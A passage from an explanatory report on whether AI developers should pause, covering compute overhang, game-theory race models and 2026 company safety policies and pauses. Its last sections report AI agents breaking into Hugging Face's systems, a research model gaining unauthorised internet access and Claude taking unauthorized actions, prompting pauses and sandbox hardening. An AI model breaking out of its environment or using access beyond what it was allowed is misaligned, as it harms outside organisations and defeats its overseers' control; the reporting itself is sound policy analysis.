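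That last point is weaker if a pause covers only the training of new models, because companies would still want chips to serve customers. One reader of the AI Impacts blog also objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, and Stein-Perlman himself doubted that close historical parallels exist. The search therefore gives some reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to overhang, but little idea of how large the overhang would be for AI.

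*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, distinguishes two conclusions people draw from overhang: that it makes a pause harmful, and that it makes a pause less helpful than it looks. Gan's numbers support only the second, weaker claim, because 20 percent is worse than 15 but far better than 75. The stronger claim would be true only if rushing made each advance much more dangerous, and Gan's model assumes that it doesn't.

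A limit can be designed to reduce the problem. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually, or safety audits of large training runs, instead of a ceiling that simply expires. He also points out that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or sharing fewer ideas, create no overhang.

### Whether slowing now uses up slowing later

If people could slow AI down only once, the value of late time would be a strong reason to wait. Stein-Perlman thinks that buying time now mostly doesn't prevent anyone from buying it later, and that a policy that slows dangerous AI today would make similar policies more likely in future.

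The history of genetic engineering supports him. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted all experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. After a conference the following year, strict guidelines replaced the ban. Scientists have since relaxed some of them, but AI Impacts notes that the rules are still stricter than before the ban. It also argues that regulation is generally easier to pass than to repeal, partly because the coalition that passed a temporary measure still exists when the measure is about to expire.

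But an early pause could also make people less willing to accept a later one. Bostrom warns that people may conclude the early pause was pointless. People who warn of a catastrophe could also lose credibility if none follows. Stein-Perlman's claim is therefore more convincing for measures that people can keep and tighten, such as audits, than for a dramatic halt with few visible results. Overhang is another reason for caution, because a limit that ends abruptly can shorten the late period directly.

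Stein-Perlman makes an exception for leads, since a company that uses up its lead now won't have it later. A temporary ban on the largest training runs, for example, holds back the leading companies while the others catch up. He recommends slowing AI in ways that preserve the lead, either by slowing everyone about equally, as more expensive compute would, or slowing the followers more, as reduced diffusion would.

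This exception covers the choice Gan models. The leader is assumed to have a year before a rival catches up, and the twelve-month pause uses all of it, so the leader can't pause both at the start of takeoff and at month 9.2.

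## How competition makes developers accept more risk

In Gan's model, rivals limit how long the company can pause, but the calculation leaves out the pressure to end the pause early or skip a test because a rival is catching up. Game theorists study this kind of pressure by asking what players do when each one's result also depends on the others' choices. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own.

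The oldest well-known model of an AI race predicts that competition will push developers to drop precautions. But two analyses from 2026 suggest that purely self-interested developers may hold back if they think the danger is great enough and expect their rivals to hold back too.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

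The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − E to each of the other teams, where E is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds when E = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when E = 1.

The range μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ = 4, it gains only a quarter of that difference.

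In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × E more than losing to another team, so it gains ε × s × E/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

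s = μ/(E × n)

In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities choose a safety level, s, equal to μ/(nE). Here n is the number of teams, μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race, and E is how much each team dislikes a rival winning. If μ/(nE) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With μ = 1 and E = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the probability is 80 percent. An extra team raises the danger because each team expects to win less often, so it has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

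In the second version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(E(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1. More capable teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. The second team could overtake the leader by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − E) if it let the leader win. To make overtaking pointless, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/E. If the top two teams are equally capable, Δ is zero and neither takes any precautions.

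Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall probability of disaster. When μ is small, it is

- 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(E(n − 1) + 1)] if teams know only their own capability
- 1 − μ/[E(n + 1)] if they know everyone's

The table applies these formulas, and their counterparts for larger μ, to some examples.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity, E | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
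|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in every comparison. Adding teams does the same, except when skill matters a lot, enmity is moderate and teams know only their own capability. Five teams are then slightly safer than two, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

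In this model, ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge of them. Whether knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own depends on the other conditions. When teams know only their own, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means every team is weak. When they know everyone's, a disaster requires only a close race, which can happen between strong teams too. This is why the risk in the last column is so much higher when μ = 4.

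These results depend on the front-runner winning for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the two-country set-up but adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably a higher score wins. At m = 6, a country that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 percent. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small advantage settles the race. In a version of the model where the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both countries take fewer precautions, since each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

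Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weak competitors take the most risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in the race and their opponents' behaviour both affected how safely they played. However, these findings came from exploratory analyses rather than planned ones, and players risked only their own results, not a disaster for everyone. Falling behind may also reduce risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states and finds that a laggard that is not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

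### When restraint answers restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, someone always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to do it. Carlsmith considers two countries that can also choose not to rush. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good the outcomes would be if humanity survives, but doing so shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, an order its rival leads at v, and a shared order at w. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first.

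| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × w | 0.4 × v |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2 × v |

If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too only if the shared order is worth more than about 0.56 (0.9w > 0.5, so w > 5/9). If the rival rushes, rushing is always better, because 0.25 + 0.2v exceeds 0.4v for any v up to 1.

Suppose that v is 0.25 and that the shared order is halfway between the two others, so w is 0.625. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.56, rushing alone 0.50, mutual rushing 0.30, and holding back alone 0.10. The rival may see the same payoffs with itself as the safer developer. They can't both be right, but their choices depend on what they believe.

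This game is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both rush. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Carlsmith's example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if w falls to 0.5. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.45, which is still better than mutual rushing, but each country would gain by rushing while the other held back.

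In a prisoner's dilemma, countries need enforcement or some other change in the payoffs before they will hold back, while in a stag hunt it can be enough for each to believe that the other will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a country that is sure its rival will rush has good reason to rush as well.

A stag hunt can still require a lot of trust. With the values above, a country gains 0.06 by holding back if its rival does the same, but loses 0.20 if the rival rushes. It should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 76 percent likely to do so. If the shared order were worth 0.8, a 48 percent chance would be enough.

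The argument also depends on restraint reducing the risk of extinction by enough. If restraint lowered the risk only to 30 percent, the shared order would have to be worth more than 0.71 instead of 0.56. Doubts about how much researchers would achieve with extra time therefore weaken the case for mutual restraint, even between countries that trust each other.

Restraint depends above all on each country believing that rushing is dangerous. Suppose a country rates outcomes from 0 for extinction to 1 for a world it leads, and rates a shared order at 0.625. Even if mutual restraint removed all risk, the country would hold back only if it put the risk of rushing alone above 37.5 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, it would have to value the shared order above 0.9. A government might well do so, since a shared world could seem nearly as good as one it leads when compared with extinction. But governments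 that care a great deal about leading will race unless they think the danger is very large.

Carlsmith points out that the situation is no longer a stag hunt if one player denies the danger. Suppose, with the same values, that the rival's leaders see no risk of extinction. They expect 1 from rushing alone and 0.625 from mutual restraint, so they rush whatever the other country does. They don't want an agreement either, because they also expect 0.625 if both rush and each wins half the time, and more if they think they are ahead. The cautious country then expects 0.10 from restraint and 0.30 from rushing, so it rushes too, even though it thinks the race could kill everyone.

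Carlsmith notes that two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, because either could fail. If the failures were independent and either one were fatal, only 20 percent of races would end in survival. A country would then do better to hold back, even if its rival rushed, as long as it valued the rival's order more than a third as much as its own. If both countries reasoned this way, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium.

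Not everyone agrees that AI development is a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, although every player would prefer coordinated restraint. This is partly because players treat falling behind as a certain and immediate catastrophe, and an AI disaster as a possible future one. In Carlsmith's example, this means a very low v. If v is 0 and the shared order is halfway between the other two, w is 0.5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

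*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that in some races the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter players. If a catastrophe would harm each player just as much no matter who causes it, the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with being beaten to it. The same happens in Carlsmith's example if the rival is sure to rush and both countries' systems are equally risky. But if the rival holds back, a country that also holds back avoids most of the danger, so the harm doesn't cancel out. The disagreement is mainly about whether a player that waits can expect the other to wait too.

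*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to Carlsmith's conclusion, with a lower estimate of the danger. It assumes that each country either pauses completely or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. By the arithmetic above, a pause that removed a 15 percent risk would be the best response to a rival's pause if the shared order were worth more than 0.85.

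### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The countries Carlsmith describes choose only once, but developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so firms at full speed advance faster than it does.

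The hazard is zero unless a firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on how far ahead the more capable firm is. This is a state hazard, meaning that a firm that pauses above the threshold remains exposed until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
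|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of safety progress, as a share of full development speed | 0.5 |
| α | Monthly growth in a firm's profit from its own progress at full speed | 5% |
| β | Monthly fall in a firm's profit from its rival's progress at full speed | 4% |
| r | Monthly rate at which firms discount future profit | 3% |
| λ | Effective hazard: the constant monthly hazard that would make racing exactly as costly to the firms as the real, changing hazard does | varies |

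The values in the last column are made up for illustration, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate real ones.

Suppose that both firms are level with each other and exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, meaning that both develop at speed g, they stay at the threshold and face no hazard. Each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) a month. A stream of profit that grows at a steady rate is worth the current profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate, so pacing is worth

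1/[r − g(α − β)]

per unit of current profit. If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but may end at any time. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so racing is worth

1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, that is, if r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing. Pacing is better for both when it avoids a hazard at least that large. In the example, the cutoff is 0.5 × 1 percent, or 0.5 percent a month.

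Below this cutoff, racing is the only equilibrium. A firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it would abandon any permanent pacing.

There is also an upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 2.5 percent a month in the example. Above it, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Permanent racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. This cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. It gives up some growth from its own progress in both cases, but it suffers less from its rival's progress only if the rival slows down too.

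Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, pacing from a tie is worth 16 percent more to each firm than racing. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. It slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from the agreed speed.

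If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the example's cutoffs correspond to about a 6 percent and a 26 percent chance of disaster each year. A 5 percent yearly chance would therefore not stop these firms from racing, although most people would surely find it intolerable. Both cutoffs would double if the two profit rates doubled. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

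Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by matching it. Greater patience can also help if the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety. If the hazard is constant, a larger β can help too. It means that each firm's progress hurts the others more, so firms gain less from racing together and a lower hazard is enough to make them prefer joint pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity never reduces the danger, because teams choose only once and can't reward each other for holding back.

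Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms don't reach it from every starting point. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much profit and involves too much exposure to risk, so the leader races forever. Firms that want to pace therefore need to begin before safety has fallen far behind.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

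Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger, and suggested that teams keep theirs secret in some situations. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. In one version of their model, a new capability stays hidden for L months, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly stops restraining its pace can race unnoticed for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed progress, where g is the restrained pace as a fraction of full speed. Once its rival finds out, the rival can race too but can no longer close the gap.

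If the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only when the lag is short enough. The table uses the same illustrative rates as before and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Monthly hazard when racing | Longest lag at which firms still pace |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2 months |
| 1% | 10.5 months |
| 2% | 46 months |

When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a short period of secrecy is enough to end pacing. If its advantage over racing is above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue however long the secrecy lasts.

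The two results conflict less than they seem to, because developers learn different things about their rivals in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose their precautions once. A team that learns that a rival is close behind gives up some precautions to stay ahead. It can't make its caution depend on the rival's, because neither can respond to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether the other firm is still holding back and can respond at any time. A firm that expects its rival to notice cheating quickly has less reason to cheat. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

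Even without agreements, openness about capabilities can be safer than secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart, and harder when they learn they are close together. For the parameters they plot, it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when luck matters a great deal, and high near the end. If so, openness about capabilities could become more dangerous just as AI approaches critical levels, unless the developers can also respond to each other's restraint.

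Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles and the US Air Force privately believed that it was far behind, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet satellite programme was slightly ahead, and started the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information, so the cases illustrate their argument but do not test it.

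*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can't restart once they stop, and that learn of each other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time before its rival follows.

In a further version, each firm also fears its rival may be an irrational type that never stops, like Carlsmith's player who denies the danger. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

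At intermediate trust, faster news of a rival's actions can at first make things worse. A firm that could have stopped together with its rival now prefers to keep racing until it confirms that the rival has stopped. In one example, the probability that a rival is rational is about 8 percent (odds of 0.09 to 1). Immediate stopping is no longer an equilibrium once the average delay in news falls to about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to about 0.56. At delays between these two values, both firms keep racing.

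The most useful information is a quick, reliable answer to whether a rival is keeping to its limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this could come from outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, working inside the companies. A public ranking of who is closest to the next breakthrough is riskier, especially if the companies cannot respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

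### What the models leave out

None of the three models lets developers decide how much safety research to do. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take precautions but learn nothing from them. Carlsmith assumes that going slower lowers the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If firms that slowed down put more compute into safety, as the company Gan describes can, the threshold would advance faster and pacing would become more attractive. If safety researchers needed the newest models for their work, pacing could slow the threshold's advance as well.

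These models also leave out diffusion, the spread of the leader's advances to its rivals. A laggard loses some of this help when the leader stops, so a pause would set the leader back less than the models imply. The models leave out new competitors as well, though a third firm that started racing could undo the restraint of two others.

The players in these models don't learn about the danger as they go. Armstrong and colleagues' teams know exactly how risky their choices are, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly how the hazard grows. The only disaster in the models ends the game, so nobody can learn from it. Real developers disagree about the danger and revise their views. A serious accident short of catastrophe might convince a sceptical company to hold back, and a year without one might convince a cautious company to speed up.

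Each company or country is also modeled as a single decision-maker, but a chief executive who wants to slow down may have investors who don't, and a government may have several rival companies within its borders. Fudenberg and Koh left out any regulator who could change the payoffs because they wanted to know whether firms would slow down without one.

The game-theory models contain no measurements of real developers. In them, restraint becomes easier when developers see more danger, gain less from leading, and can quickly observe and respond to each other's choices. Whether today's companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how they value a rival's success and how dangerous they think their own systems are, both of which the models take as given.

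## What competition has done to AI developers' caution

Race models predict that developers take fewer precautions when rivals are close. A direct test would compare the same company's caution under strong and weak competition. This is hard because the leading AI companies all face close rivals and have little reason to publicise the safety tests they shorten or skip. The evidence comes from their written policies, press reports, and their decisions in the second half of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work.

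### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.2 (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

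Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It explained that the old pledge had applied whether or not other developers took similar measures. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

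An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay. It covers "highly capable" models, defined in version 3.0 as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will have one very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own safeguards are not yet as good as theirs.

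The appendix therefore requires no delay when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a cautious company is under the most pressure. The promise for when Anthropic is ahead may seldom apply, since Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The promise to match careful competitors stops applying as soon as one of them is careless or reveals too little for Anthropic to judge.

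Still, conditional promises can support restraint. If every leading developer promised to match the others' safeguards, each could be careful without falling behind, like the two countries that hold back in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Anthropic hopes its commitments will help avoid a "race to the bottom" in this way. An unconditional pledge doesn't reward rivals for being careful, because they benefit from it whatever they do.

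Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, even when the appendix doesn't require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway.

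Competition is a documented cause of the 2026 change, because Anthropic itself gives it as the reason. But Anthropic was acting on a forecast, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes a second reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because under the old policy this could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. That incentive would exist without rivals, although rivals make a pause more expensive. Neither reason shows whether Anthropic went on to treat any particular model less carefully.

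In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most capable models. It wrote that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

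The clause drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Its conditions make it narrower than its first sentence suggests, but OpenAI decides for itself whether they are met. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet just when it matters, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may seem to add little risk.

There is less evidence about actual testing. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which is the kind of corner-cutting that race models predict. However, the updated framework provided for automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automated tests take less time. A shorter review may therefore be just as thorough, and its length doesn't show why a company shortened it.

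### Competition among car inspectors

Other industries offer better measurements. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, so an inspector can please them by passing cars that should fail, though this breaks the law and adds to pollution. Price restrictions made it harder for facilities to attract customers by charging less, which made leniency a more useful way to compete.

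Inspection facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which suggests they were lenient because unhappy drivers could easily go elsewhere. New facilities also appeared to use leniency to break into the market.

The size of the data set makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the study is observational. Nobody assigned competitors to facilities at random, and the researchers inferred leniency from patterns in the results rather than seeing inspectors cheat.

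The comparison with AI developers is loose. A driver gains from a lenient test and bears almost none of the extra pollution. A company that uses an AI agent, however, may suffer directly if the agent ignores its instructions, so some customers will reward caution. AI developers also compete on price and capability, and a catastrophe would harm the developer along with everyone else. The study makes it plausible that competition erodes safety standards when customers don't want them, but we can't infer from it how strong the effect is for AI.

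It applies more directly to the people who check AI companies. A reviewer whom the companies hire and can replace has much the same incentives as a car inspector. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. Since late April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers.

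### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for successful attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training, evaluations, other research and product work were continuing when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

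OpenAI also slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It said on August 7 that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, because the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient, and it launched the model within days.

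Anthropic had its own incidents, which it disclosed on July 30. It then stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to OODA Loop. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic gave no date for resuming the outside evaluations.

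Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. Its tests missed something important, but that does not show that competition caused the incidents by pushing Anthropic to rush its testing.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed both on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

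The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said on October 22 that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

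On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt outlasted the pause in training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted November 18, still cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards.

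Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

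### What the pauses cost and gained

The delays were short, but the leads are short too, so the table compares the delays with a lead of three months. The last column uses Gan's fitted yield to estimate how much of the later hazard ordinary safety research would remove over the same period. This estimate gives only a rough sense of scale, because the yield is derived from a judgment and describes the takeoff period.

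| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Later hazard removed at Gan's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | 14 days | 15% | 4% |
| OpenAI, September to October | 11 days | 12% | 3% |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 42 days | at least 46% | at least 11% |

None of these delays stopped all capabilities research, so the companies probably lost less of their leads than the table suggests. They also spent much of the time on security rather than on the research that Gan's yield represents.

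Permanent safeguards may delay a company more than a short pause does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring increases its compute use by about 20 percent. Suppose this overhead applied to all its capability research and total compute stayed the same. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, research would slow by about 9 percent. OpenAI would lose about a month of progress each year, slightly more than in its two training pauses combined.

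The monitoring can also interrupt work at any time. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity that triggered a top-priority alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A company under competitive pressure could relax a rule like this, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a cancelled release.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. Outside experts gave Fortune only one figure, $4 million to $15 million for the compute used to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which doesn't include the lost training time.

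### Why the companies paused

Both companies said they needed time to improve security. Anthropic wanted to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This explanation fits what the companies fixed before resuming and what they had stopped, which was mostly training and testing in which models act by themselves. A company could pause for this reason with little concern for the rest of the world. If it cannot contain its own agents, it has good reason to stop them whatever its rivals do. Protecting model weights also helps it compete, because it prevents rivals from stealing them.

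Liability probably mattered as well, though this is inferred from the companies' situation and no one has documented it as a motive. Agents had entered other organisations' systems, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

Concern for their reputations could have made the companies either more or less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that in August both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might dislike a delayed product, but they might dislike another break-in more. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before it announced the delay to pretraining. The announcement came too late to impress investors before the sale, although the company may have made the decision earlier.

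Employees also put pressure on the companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said many OpenAI researchers were worried because the problem had turned out to be more widespread than they first thought. AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so competition for staff can encourage caution if researchers prefer to work for a careful company.

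The role of regulation is harder to judge. OpenAI slowed Astra under its own framework and informed the White House voluntarily. But it also says its practices align with emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. Such laws may have made it riskier to ignore the framework, even if no regulator ordered a pause.

A chip shortage could make a pause cheaper, since a company can use the freed chips to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. This shortage came too late to explain the August pause, but it may have lowered the cost of the September one.

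Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the best evidence of caution for its own sake, because no incident at the company directly prompted it. But the delay came after months of incidents across the industry, and Amodei had been publicly calling for slower development since September. His case would have looked weak if his own company had accepted no delay.

### Restraint without an agreement

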